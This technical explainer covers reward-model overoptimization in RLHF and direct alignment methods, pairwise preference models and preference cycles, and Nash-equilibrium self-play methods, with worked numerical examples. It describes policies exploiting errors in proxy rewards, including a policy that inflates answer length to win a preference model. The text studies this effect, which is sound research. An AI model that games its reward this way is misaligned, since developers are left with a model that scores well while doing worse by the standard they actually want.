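To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each, and used the larger one to score 16,000 sequences written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, except that the larger model's scores for random tokens could have fitted either kind of tail. They then used an algorithm designed for attacking language models to search for high-scoring sequences. The best one scored 2.24, while the chat model's sequences averaged 0.33. But the chat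 model was so unlikely to write that sequence that a policy using it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the chat model, and its average score would be only about 0.02 higher.

Light-tailed scores suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts. If errors were light-tailed and independent of the gold score, the gold score should not fall, but Gao and colleagues found that it does. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on the gold score, although OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

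An example from their paper shows how dependence can do the damage. Gold scores follow a standard normal distribution. Responses with a gold score between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Keeping only the responses with a proxy score above 1 gives an average gold score of 0.74. If the threshold rises to 4, the average drops to 0.32, because almost everything that scores so high is a mediocre response with a large error. (Kwa and colleagues say the average tends to zero as the threshold rises. In fact it turns up again and slowly approaches 1, the top of the range in which errors occur. Either way, the gain stays bounded.)

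### The fitted curves for best-of-n and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall with GPT-3 models on the prompts used for InstructGPT, using a 6-billion-parameter gold model in place of people. They kept 10% of the comparisons for testing, and most runs used a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. They optimised against each proxy both by best-of-n sampling and by reinforcement learning with PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how far each update moves the policy. In most of the reinforcement learning runs, they set the penalty for moving away from the reference policy to zero.

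They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy. With the initial policy's average gold score set to zero, the curves that fitted best were

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method, so β values from the two formulas can't be compared.

The gold score peaks where its derivative with respect to d is zero. For best-of-n, the derivative is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), where the gold score is α²/(4β). The score returns to zero at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the derivative is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score is βe^(α/β − 1).

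The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling follows from n alone. Let u be the share of the reference policy's responses that score below the one chosen. For a single random response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is n · u^(n−1), and averaging the logarithm of that density gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This treats scores as continuous, so that no two samples tie.

With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n sampling reaches near n = 147. The gain is 0.83 at n = 10, 1.00 at the peak, 0.95 at n = 1,000, and 0.66 at n = 60,000. A developer who stopped at ten samples would get most of the benefit with far fewer samples than the peak requires. For reinforcement learning, with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, or 7.4 nats, with a gain of 1.36.

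Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it still held when they later ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The form of the reinforcement learning curve is less certain. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes to the policy, and they chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse.

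Larger proxies had smaller values of β, so their gold scores peaked higher. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than the smaller one because it started with a higher gold score, but its score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n sampling to reach a given proxy score, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods. They looked much more alike in a plot of gold scores against proxy scores, where reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

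"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also reports separate runs with a KL penalty. The penalty raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score there, so it had the same effect as stopping training early. The paper warns that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The result fits the view of Kwa and colleagues that the penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

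### The same curve without a separate reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether direct methods, which never query a frozen reward model, have the same problem. They studied DPO, IPO and SLiC, a related method whose loss is zero once the winner leads by a fixed margin. With each method, they trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using seven values of β. In place of a gold score, they had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries of 256 new posts with summaries written by people.

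For all three methods, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. The smallest model's win rate began to fall almost immediately. With a loose KL constraint, most 6.9-billion-parameter runs peaked within the first quarter of a single pass through the data. By then the model had trained on each comparison at most once, so repetition cannot have caused the decline. IPO's win rate fell least, with little or no decline at the largest size, which gives some support for its finite target.

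Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d (the square root of the KL divergence), fitted about equally well. The results confirm that the win rate rises and then falls as the KL divergence grows, but they don't show which of the two formulas is better.

Strictly speaking, exploitation requires a proxy that stays fixed while the policy searches for its errors. In a direct method such as DPO, the policy and its implicit reward change together, and Rafailov and colleagues look for the cause of overoptimization in what the loss leaves undetermined. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference policy. In the data, the first response beats the second once and loses to it once, and the third never appears. The DPO loss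 is lowest whenever the first two have equal probabilities, so a policy that gives them 50% each has the same loss as one that gives them 0.5% each and the unseen response 99%.

A small experiment tested whether training moves probability to unseen responses. It used a decision tree with three actions at each step, and a recurrent neural network learned from three example paths and then from a single comparison. All three training methods shifted a substantial share of probability to paths outside the data, though the amount varied considerably between runs. This shows that the shift can happen in a small tree. The falling win rates of the Pythia models are consistent with the same shift, but the experiment doesn't measure how much of their decline it explains.

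Checking how accurately the implicit reward ranks pairs of responses gives little warning of overoptimisation, because for a given model size this accuracy had no discernible relation to the win rate. Correcting for length removes one obvious shortcut, but DPO with this correction still overoptimised, and under tight KL constraints it did worse than ordinary DPO.

### How much optimisation the data can support

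All these curves depend on the quality of the proxy, and therefore on how many comparisons it was trained on. Gao and colleagues found that a proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was hardly better than chance, whatever its size. Repeating the same data didn't help. The test loss was 0.686 after one pass through 2,000 comparisons and 0.684 after four, while a single pass through 8,000 reduced it to 0.655. More data raised gold scores and reduced overoptimisation, but they could not find a simple formula for the effect.

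Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, each possible response has a gold score drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and each response suits a given prompt with probability p. A dataset of M comparisons reveals something about the responses in it and nothing about the rest. Let K be the policy's KL budget, in nats. The average gain in gold score over a reference policy that knows nothing of the scores then satisfies

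gain ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The proof derives one limit from the KL budget and another from the data. For the budget, it uses a standard inequality that relates a policy's average score to its divergence from the reference policy, which gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Since d = √K, this limit is linear in d, like the early part of the best-of-n curve.

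The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average no more than 2pM suit a given prompt. The data give no information about any other response, so its expected gold score is the average. A policy can therefore do no better than pick the best suitable response among those compared, or an average one if all of them are worse. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution lies on average at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean. Substituting 1 + 2pM for N, where the 1 counts the average response, gives the limit. It holds however the comparisons are used, so a policy can't exceed it by using a better reward model.

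The cap on the gain depends on the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so adding data raises it only slightly. With p = 0.001, the cap is 3.58σ at 300,000 comparisons and 3.77σ at 600,000, an increase of about 5%. Doubling the cap from 3.58σ would take about 65 trillion comparisons. At 300,000 comparisons, the data rather than the budget limits the gain once the budget exceeds 6.4 nats, which best-of-n sampling reaches near n = 1,600.

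Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons and reward model can achieve a gain of the same order as the cap, even with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry formula. This result requires p√(2M) to be at least 4, which means at least 8 million comparisons when p = 0.001. The example just given doesn't meet that requirement, so the cap still holds there, but the result doesn't guarantee that a method can get close to it.

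The theorem limits the gain but doesn't imply a decline. As K grows, the bound rises and then stays flat. The gold score also never falls in the construction that proves the bound achievable. The proxy score in that construction is each response's expected gold score given the data, so increasing K can't make the best available choice worse on average. A decline requires a proxy that is confidently wrong about some responses, and the theorem doesn't describe how wrong a trained network will be.

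The team tested the dependence on data with the 70-billion-parameter gold model and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. For each training prompt, they drew 600 responses from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 chat model and paired them. They trained each proxy for one pass through its data. For evaluation, they scored 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score from best-of-n sampling for any n up to 8,192. They did the same for an idealised version of KL-penalised training, which reweights the 8,192 responses by the exponential of their proxy scores.

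For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy with noiseless labels and best-of-n sampling, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score across ten dataset sizes M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, one in √M 80.3%, and one in M 57.1%. In the other settings, the √(log M) line explained between 94.7% and 99.1%. The lower values all came from noisy labels, about a third of which disagreed with the gold model's ranking.

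These results rule out a steep return to data in the range tested, but they are much weaker evidence that the return follows √(log M) rather than log M. From 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the two curves have nearly the same shape. When scaled to agree at both ends, they differ by at most about 4% of the total rise. At 0.6 billion parameters, statistical tests could not distinguish them, and with noisy labels log M fitted slightly better. With noiseless labels, √(log M) fitted better for the two larger proxies.

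The peaks are also more favourable than a developer could expect, because Aouad and colleagues chose the best n using gold scores on the evaluation prompts, whereas a developer has to decide when to stop without knowing those scores. Both optimisation methods only selected or reweighted responses from the reference policy, so the law remains untested on a policy changed by training. It is also untested on human preferences. In the four prompts the team examined, the gold scores were not quite normally distributed and had a longer tail on the low side.

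The formula suggests setting the KL budget K to roughly log(pM), so each doubling of the data allows about 0.7 nats more. The starting level is harder to find, because p is a stylised measure of how far comparisons for one prompt carry over to another, and the experiments don't estimate it.

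## Pairwise preference models and the cost of tuning against one opponent

More comparisons bring a reward model closer to the true preferences only if some set of scores can describe those preferences. A general preference model does not have this requirement, but it provides no single score to maximise, so the developer has to choose an opponent for the policy to beat.

### A cycle among three groups

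Munos and colleagues imagine three responses and a population split into three equal groups. One group always prefers y₂ to y₁, another always prefers y₁ to y₃, and the last always prefers y₃ to y₂. Each group is indifferent about the other two pairs and picks between them at random. No group has a cycle of its own. Yet a randomly chosen person prefers y₂ to y₁ with probability

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3

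and the same sum gives y₁ a 2/3 chance against y₃, and y₃ a 2/3 chance against y₂.

No scores reproduce these preferences. Under Bradley-Terry, y₂ would have to score log 2 (about 0.69) more than y₁, y₁ log 2 more than y₃, and y₃ log 2 more than y₂. These gaps add up to 3 log 2, but score differences around a cycle must sum to zero. If the comparisons cover all pairs equally, the best fit gives every response the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Its loss is 0.693, compared with 0.637 for the true probabilities.

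Changing the formula doesn't help as long as a higher score still means a better chance of being preferred. The Thurstone model, which Sun and colleagues describe, replaces the logistic distribution of annotators' biases with a normal one and fails on this example for the same reason. Both models assume that the difference between a person's two biases follows the same symmetric distribution for every pair of responses, which rules out groups that each favour a particular response in a particular comparison.

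The cycle can also arise when no one is indifferent. Suppose one person ranks the responses y₃, y₁, y₂, another ranks them y₂, y₃, y₁, and a third ranks them y₁, y₂, y₃. Two of the three prefer y₁ to y₂, two prefer y₂ to y₃, and two prefer y₃ to y₁. Social choice theorists call this the Condorcet paradox.

Munos and colleagues also consider groups of slightly unequal size. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, in the order above, y₁ has narrowly the highest fitted score, and a policy that maximises the score always gives y₁. If the shares change to 34%, 33% and 33%, the policy always gives y₂. The Nash equilibrium barely changes. It gives y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32% in the first population, and 33%, 33% and 34% in the second. Munos and colleagues argue that this near-even mix reflects a divided population better than a single answer does. However,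 the sudden switch depends on maximising the score without a penalty. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives the three responses equal probability, a policy trained on the scores fitted to the first population would give y₁ a probability of only about 38%.

### Building a model that compares two responses

The quickest way to get a general preference model is to prompt a language model to act as a judge. Munos and colleagues told a model that it was an expert summary rater, showed it a text with two summaries, and asked it to output 1 or 2. They then trained this judge on 92,820 human comparisons of summaries by minimising −log P(chosen ≻ rejected), where P is the logistic function of the network's raw output for one arbitrarily chosen token. Accuracy rose with network size, though only slightly between 3 and 11 billion parameters. At 3 billion, the trained preference model reached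 about 78% on test pairs with high-confidence labels, compared with about 76% for a reward model of the same size.

PairRM, which Jiang, Ren and Lin released in 2023, joins the prompt and the two responses into one text, with special markers between them. A classification layer at the last token predicts the winner, and the model needs no written instruction.

Both designs depend on the order of the responses, because a language model processes text from left to right. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that shuffling the order in the training data reduces the problem, but the outputs remain highly asymmetric. A developer can also run each comparison in both orders and average the results. If a comparer gives y a 70% chance when y comes first and a 40% chance when it comes second, the average is 55%. Averaging ensures that the two probabilities for a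 pair add up to one, but it doubles the number of runs. For 100 responses to one prompt, a reward model needs 100 runs, while a comparer needs 4,950 to compare every pair in just one order.

Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems with what they call the General Preference embedding Model (GPM). It processes each response separately, as a reward model does, but produces a short list of numbers instead of one. The numbers come in pairs, and response yᵢ has the pairs (aᵢₗ, bᵢₗ) for l = 1, …, k. The comparison score is

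s(yᵢ ≻ yⱼ | x) = Σₗ λₗ(x) · (aᵢₗ bⱼₗ − bᵢₗ aⱼₗ)

and the probability that yᵢ wins is σ(s), apart from a fixed rescaling of s. The weights λₗ(x) are never negative and depend only on the prompt. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of s, so the two probabilities always add up to one. If k = 1, λ = 1 and b = 1 for every response, the score becomes aᵢ − aⱼ, which is the Bradley-Terry model. Training minimises the same log-likelihood loss as before.

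With k = 1 and numbers scaled so that a² + b² = 1, each response is a point on a circle, and s equals λ times the sine of the angle from yᵢ to yⱼ. If y₂ is at 0°, y₁ at 120° and y₃ at 240°, then y₂ leads y₁, y₁ leads y₃ and y₃ leads y₂, each by 0.87λ. Setting λ to 0.80 makes every lead equal to log 2, which reproduces the three groups' preferences exactly.

With 2k numbers per response, a model can represent any set of preferences among 2k responses, if the numbers can be any size. The theorem guarantees that suitable numbers exist for a fixed list of responses, but not that a network will compute them correctly from a text it has never seen. Zhang and colleagues' main version also scales each response's vector of numbers to length one. Then s cannot exceed the largest weight λₗ, so it can grow without limit, as score gaps can in an overfitted Bradley-Terry model, only if the weights grow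 too.

### The measured gains

Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two responses. The table gives the percentage of correct choices and includes only the best GPM at each size.

| Starting model | Preference model | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
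| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | Bradley-Terry | 67.3 | 63.4 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 74.9 |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | GPM, 6 numbers | 79.6 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 88.6 | 82.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Bradley-Terry | 88.6 | 85.8 | 91.5 | 96.5 | 90.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | GPM, 8 numbers | 93.6 | 87.5 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 91.9 |

GPM's average gain over Bradley-Terry is 7.4 points for the small model but only 1.3 for the larger one, where GPM did slightly worse on safety and reasoning. GPM beat Bradley-Terry on average with every list size tried, so choosing the best size afterwards accounts for little of the difference. Scaling each list, as a vector, to length one matters more. When Zhang and colleagues removed this scaling from the larger model but kept the prompt-dependent weights, the average fell to between 90.2% and 90.8%, about the same as Bradley-Terry.

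These gains are little evidence of how well GPM handles cycles, because a test made of separate pairs, each with a better and a worse response, contains no cycle that a score would fail to represent. GPM may just generalise better from the same comparisons, at least when the network is small.

Zhang and colleagues tested cycles separately, on four small datasets of 216 to 363 instances. GPM predicted every comparison correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model got between 50% and 63% right. They describe the Bradley-Terry result as random guessing, but any ranking of three responses must get at least one comparison in a cycle wrong, so no scores can do better than 67% if all the comparisons appear equally often. Both models trained for 50 passes, and the test used other comparisons from the same datasets. The result therefore shows that GPM can fit a cycle, but not that it would recognise one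 among new responses.

The evidence that a better preference model also produces a better policy is mixed. Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with each kind of model and evaluated it on AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares a policy's answers with those of GPT-4-turbo. Across two training methods, two preference model sizes and three rounds of training, the policy trained with GPM had the higher win rate in all 12 comparisons, but the lower win rate in 10 of them after the benchmark's correction for length.

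The policies trained with GPM wrote longer answers than the matching Bradley-Terry policies, by 65% in the most extreme case. The GPM policy in that case averaged 7.54 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions graded by GPT-4, compared with 8.26 for the Bradley-Terry policy and 8.03 before training. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPM may favor comprehensive answers that address several sides of a prompt. The fall in the MT-Bench score fits better with a policy exploiting a preference for length, although one run is weak evidence for either explanation.

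### How often real preferences form cycles

The three groups and their rankings are invented, and it is much harder to find out whether people's preferences between real responses form cycles than to construct such an example. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated whether individuals have cyclic preferences, but their argument requires only that a population has them.

Ordinary preference data can't establish whether preferences form cycles, because a cycle involves three comparisons among the same three responses and most datasets compare each response only once. Even complete triples are misleading if each pair has a single label. When three responses are equally good and every label is a coin toss, the labels form a cycle 25% of the time. A researcher needs about 70 labels per pair to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true 2/3 preference from an even split at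 the 5% significance level.

Zhang and colleagues deliberately built the cycles in their cyclic datasets, so the datasets don't measure how common cycles are. They started from UltraFeedback, whose responses have AI-generated ratings for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, and switched criteria from one comparison to the next. Response A might beat B on honesty while B beats C on helpfulness. A population whose members weigh these qualities differently could produce cycles in the same way. Zhang and colleagues also present individual examples as cycles that arise without a change of criteria, but a handful of examples isn't enough to estimate how often such cycles occur.

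Games provide some indirect evidence. Zhang and colleagues cite work by Czarnecki and colleagues, which found that strategies in games such as Go and StarCraft II have a strong overall ranking along with weaker cyclic patterns. If judgements of responses have a similar structure, a score would capture most of the differences in quality, and cycles would matter mainly between responses that are close in quality. Nobody has shown that this analogy holds for language models. A score can also fail to represent preferences that contain no cycles, as in the example of D, E and F.

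### Unfamiliar responses

A pairwise preference model still has to generalise from the pairs it has seen. If the reference policy writes a certain kind of response once in 10,000 samples, only one comparison in 100 million pairs two such responses. If training makes this kind of response common, the preference model has to judge pairs it has learned almost nothing about, and its errors on them can be as large as a reward model's.

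Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, make this dependence precise for preferences of the form that GPM uses. They consider the equilibrium policy of a penalized game under an estimated preference model, and bound its exploitability under the true preferences. The bound is a constant times the average squared error of the estimate, and the constant grows as the penalty gets weaker. The average is over responses that the policy itself produces, so a small error on the training pairs does not guarantee low exploitability once the policy has moved to other responses. The result assumes that the true preferences have the GPM form and that the features of each response are known.

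### The best response to a fixed opponent

Suppose now that the preference model is exactly right, so that only the choice of opponent can cause trouble. The simplest choice is a policy μ that never changes. The developer then maximises

P(π ≻ μ) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

IPO optimises this objective through its squared loss when it trains on a fixed dataset. The opponent is the policy, or mixture of policies, that wrote the responses in the comparisons, so a developer who uses an existing dataset may not have chosen the opponent deliberately.

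When the opponent μ is fixed, each response has a single score, its win rate against μ. Replacing the reward with this score in the closed form given earlier yields π_ref(y | x) · exp(P(y ≻ μ | x) / β) / Z(x). Fixing the opponent therefore turns the game back into maximising a score. This does not require the Bradley-Terry assumption, but the score is valid only against μ.

Take the cycle among the three groups, and let μ give y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. A response wins half the time against itself, so the win rates against μ are

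y₁: 0.6 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 = 0.500

y₂: 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 + 0.2 × 1/3 = 0.567

y₃: 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.2 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.433

Without a penalty, the best response to μ is always to give y₂, which beats μ because μ gives y₁ so often. But an opponent that always gives y₃ beats this trained policy two times in three. The trained policy's exploitability is therefore 2/3 − 1/2 = 0.167, two and a half times μ's 0.067.

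A policy that gives each response a third of the time cannot be beaten, because every response has one win, one loss and one tie against the three, which average to a win rate of exactly half. But the policy also wins only half the time against μ, whereas always giving y₂ wins 56.7%. A developer who knows for certain which opponent the policy will face has reason to prefer the best response to that opponent, but usually nobody knows this. The dataset's μ stands in for all the responses with which users might compare the policy's answers, including those of later models.

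The KL penalty limits the damage by keeping the policy near its reference, but it doesn't direct the policy towards the equilibrium. If μ is also the reference policy and β = 0.1, the solution produces y₁, y₂ and y₃ with probabilities of 55%, 36% and 9%, and its exploitability is 0.076, close to that of μ. With β = 0.02, it produces y₂ 90% of the time, and its exploitability rises to 0.134. Munos and colleagues note that, in general, nothing prevents another policy from exploiting a best response, and the best response they trained did poorly against most of their other policies.

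### Weak opponents

Training against a fixed opponent causes another problem, even without a preference cycle. As the policy improves, nearly all its responses beat the opponent, and the responses' win rates become almost equal.

Suppose Bradley-Terry holds and the policy chooses between two responses with scores of 4 and 6. Against an opponent whose responses always score 0, the two responses win 98.2% and 99.8% of the time, a difference of 1.6 percentage points. Against an opponent whose responses always score 4, they win 50% and 88% of the time, a difference of 38 points. If β = 0.1 and the reference policy assigns the two responses equal probability, the trained policy chooses the better one 54% of the time after training against the weaker opponent and 98% of the time after training against the stronger one.

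Lowering β restores the preference for the better response, but it also magnifies the preference model's errors. To get the same 98% against the weak opponent, the developer would have to divide β by about 25. If the preference model then underestimated the better response's win rate by two percentage points, it would rank the two responses in the wrong order, and the policy would strongly favour the worse one. Against the stronger opponent, an error of two points would hardly matter.

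The update that Munos and colleagues use makes the competition between preference and penalty visible. The policy produces a response y, the opponent produces y′, and training changes the log probability of y in proportion to

P(y ≻ y′ | x) − 1/2 − β · log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

Only differences between responses matter here, because a constant added to this expression for every response cancels out on average. If almost every response has a win probability between 0.97 and 0.99, the preference part varies by only 0.02. Munos and colleagues chose β = 0.008 for their pairwise methods. At that value, the penalty part lowers the expression by 0.08 for a response whose log probability has risen by 10 nats. That is four times the range of the preference part, so the penalty largely determines which way the policy moves. They chose a larger weight, 0.05, for their ordinary reward model. They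 picked both values by trial, and the smaller one fits the narrow range of win rates.

The results of Munos and colleagues also show that win rates against a weak opponent can make large differences between policies look small. They trained 13 policies from the same supervised starting model and used PaLM 2 Large, a much larger language model, to judge the summaries. Every trained policy beat the starting model between 94% and 99% of the time. The highest and lowest of these win rates, 99.0% and 94.3%, differ by less than five points, but the policy with the highest rate beat the one with the lowest 85% of the time in direct comparison. Bradley-Terry would predict 86% from the two win rates, so in this case they still reflect the difference between the policies. Smaller differences are harder to detect. Under Bradley-Terry, a policy that beats the starting model 98.5% of the time should win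 57% of its comparisons with one that beats it 98.0% of the time, but with the study's 2,000 samples per pair, a gap of half a point is about the size of the sampling error.

Zhang and colleagues' own training method replaces the win rate with the average log-odds of winning, log(P / (1 − P)). If Bradley-Terry holds, a response's log-odds against any opponent are its score minus the opponent's. The same opponent score is subtracted for every response, so a weak opponent no longer shrinks the differences between responses. In the example, the two responses' log-odds differ by 2 against any opponent. But this brings back the unbounded scale that IPO was designed to avoid, and a preference model has to estimate the difference between a 98% and a 99.8% chance from very few recorded losses. Using log-odds doesn't help with cycles either. Against μ in the three-group example, the average log-odds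 are 0 for y₁, 0.28 for y₂ and −0.28 for y₃, so the best response is still to give y₂.

### Win rate and reward when Bradley-Terry holds

When a policy can't choose its responses freely, reward and win rate can rank policies differently even under Bradley-Terry preferences. In the earlier example from Munos and colleagues, a fixed two-to-one mixture of the first two responses had a higher average score than the third response, but the third response won slightly more than half of the comparisons between them. This happens because the average score counts the second response's large lead in full, while a comparison can't count for more than one win.

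The better of the two policies also depends on the opponent. Against an opponent that always gives the first response, the mixture wins 63% of the time and the third response wins 67%. Against one that always gives the second response, the mixture wins 23% of the time and the third response wins 18%. The restriction prevents the developer's own policy from always giving the second response, but it doesn't apply to anyone else's model. So a policy can be fitted to one opponent even when a single score describes every preference correctly.

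## How self-play looks for a policy that no opponent beats

To avoid fitting a policy to one opponent, a developer could train a best response to the current policy each round and make the result the new opponent. This makes no progress in the cycle among the three groups. The best response to always giving y₂ is always giving y₃, the best response to that is always giving y₁, and the best response to that is always giving y₂ again. Each of these policies loses to its successor two times in three, so exploitability stays at 0.167. *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* notes that this greedy form of self-play is unstable. Practical methods take smaller steps, but they differ in how they limit each step and in which equilibrium they approach.

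### One policy on both sides

The two players' win rates always add up to one, which *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) writes as a matrix identity. Every policy therefore wins exactly half the time against itself.

By von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928, the first player has a policy that guarantees some win rate v against any opponent, and the second player has a policy that keeps the first player's win rate from exceeding v. The second player can therefore guarantee itself a win rate of 1 − v. The game is the same for both players, so their guarantees must be equal, which means v = 1 − v and v is one half. A policy that guarantees one half is an equilibrium when both players use it.

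Because the game is symmetric, two players who start with the same policy and follow the same rule stay identical, so the developer can train one network and sample both responses from it. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) does this to save the memory that a second trained model would need. The paper also describes the equilibrium as unique, which is true of the game with a KL penalty but not always of the original game, where every policy would be an equilibrium if people were indifferent between all responses.

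### Multiplicative weights on a cycle

The simplest cautious update is multiplicative weights, which raises the probability of each response according to its win rate against the current policy:

π_next(y) = π_t(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_t)) / Z_t

Here η is the step size and Z_t makes the probabilities add up to one. The formula is the earlier penalised best response, with the current policy as both opponent and reference and 1/η as the penalty weight.

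In the three-group cycle, if the policy starts at (0.60, 0.20, 0.20), the win rates are 0.500, 0.567 and 0.433. With η = 3, the update multiplies the three probabilities by 4.48, 5.47 and 3.67. Dividing by the sum gives (0.595, 0.242, 0.162). The policy has moved towards y₂, which had the highest win rate, but the KL divergence from the uniform equilibrium to the policy has risen from 0.145 to 0.153 nats. Further updates continue the pattern.

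| Updates | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | KL divergence | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.145 | 0.067 |
| 1 | 0.595 | 0.242 | 0.162 | 0.153 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 0.377 | 0.518 | 0.105 | 0.197 | 0.045 |
| 13 | 0.070 | 0.431 | 0.499 | 0.300 | 0.060 |
| 22 | 0.496 | 0.043 | 0.461 | 0.443 | 0.070 |
| Average of all 23 policies | 0.272 | 0.350 | 0.378 | 0.010 | 0.013 |

The most common response changes from y₁ to y₂, then to y₃, and returns to y₁ after 22 updates. By then the policy is further from equilibrium and slightly more exploitable than at the start.

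The divergence has to rise here. Each update changes it by log Z_t − η · P(π_Nash ≻ π_t). The uniform policy wins exactly half the time against every policy in this game, so the second term is always η/2. The first term is at least η/2, because the current policy's average win rate against itself is one half and the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. With smaller steps, the outward drift shrinks faster than the movement around the circle, so the policy follows an almost closed loop. Wang and colleagues report the same difficulty in Kuhn poker, a small card game, where standard reinforcement learning methods left the latest policy far from equilibrium.

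### Why the average can converge

The average in the last row of the table does much better than the latest policy. A response can't keep beating the average for long, because each win raises its probability, and a probability can't exceed one. After T updates, the log probability of y has grown by η times the sum of its win rates, minus the sum of the log Z_t. This growth can't exceed log(1/π₁(y)), where π₁ is the starting policy. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, log Z_t is at most η/2 + η²/8. Together these give

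P(y ≻ average) − 1/2 ≤ log(1/π₁(y)) / (ηT) + η/8

A step size proportional to 1/√T balances the two terms and reduces the right-hand side to √(log(1/π₁(y)) / (2T)). Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) state a theorem of this form for their method, SPPO, in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Game theorists call this average-iterate convergence, because the average of the policies approaches the equilibrium. In last-iterate convergence, the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium.

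The bound also depends on the starting policy. If every response starts with a probability of at least 0.2, about 320 updates guarantee that the average has an exploitability below 0.05. The same guarantee against a response that starts with a probability of e^(−100), which is not unusual for a long text, takes 20,000 updates.

Using the average also takes a lot of storage. Averaging the networks' weights doesn't average their output probabilities, so the developer has to keep every policy and pick one at random for each response. At two bytes per parameter, 23 copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take 368 gigabytes. Munos and colleagues also tried Nash-EMA, which needs less storage because it trains against a running average of past weights. They describe this as a first-order approximation to the mixture of past policies. The approximation is reasonable when those policies differ little,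 but the convergence proof for the true average doesn't cover Nash-EMA.

Fictitious play, a method from 1951, has the same storage problem because in each round it trains a best response to the uniform mixture of all past policies. In constant-sum games, that mixture converges to an equilibrium.

### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the latest policy converges and the developer can discard the earlier ones. MD stands for mirror descent, the family of methods to which multiplicative weights belongs. Each update has two steps. The developer first mixes the current policy with the reference policy:

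π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1 − ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ)

The symbol ∝ means that the right-hand side still has to be divided by its sum. This is a geometric mixture, which averages log probabilities, and β is the weight of the KL penalty. The next policy is then a cautious response to the mixture:

π_next(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · P(y ≻ π_mix))

With the same starting policy, η = 3, β = 0.1 and a uniform reference, the exponents are 0.7 for the policy and 0.3 for the reference. The mixing step changes the policy from (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) to (0.519, 0.241, 0.241). The win rates against this mixture are 0.500, 0.546 and 0.454, and the response step then produces (0.517, 0.275, 0.208). The KL divergence from the uniform equilibrium to the policy falls from 0.145 to 0.075, and a second update reduces it to 0.039.

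The example makes Nash-MD look better than it generally would, because the reference policy it mixes in happens to be the equilibrium. Mixing alone reduces the divergence to 0.070, and the response step then raises it slightly, as multiplicative weights did. With any other reference, Nash-MD approaches the equilibrium of the penalised game, which generally differs from the equilibrium of the original game.

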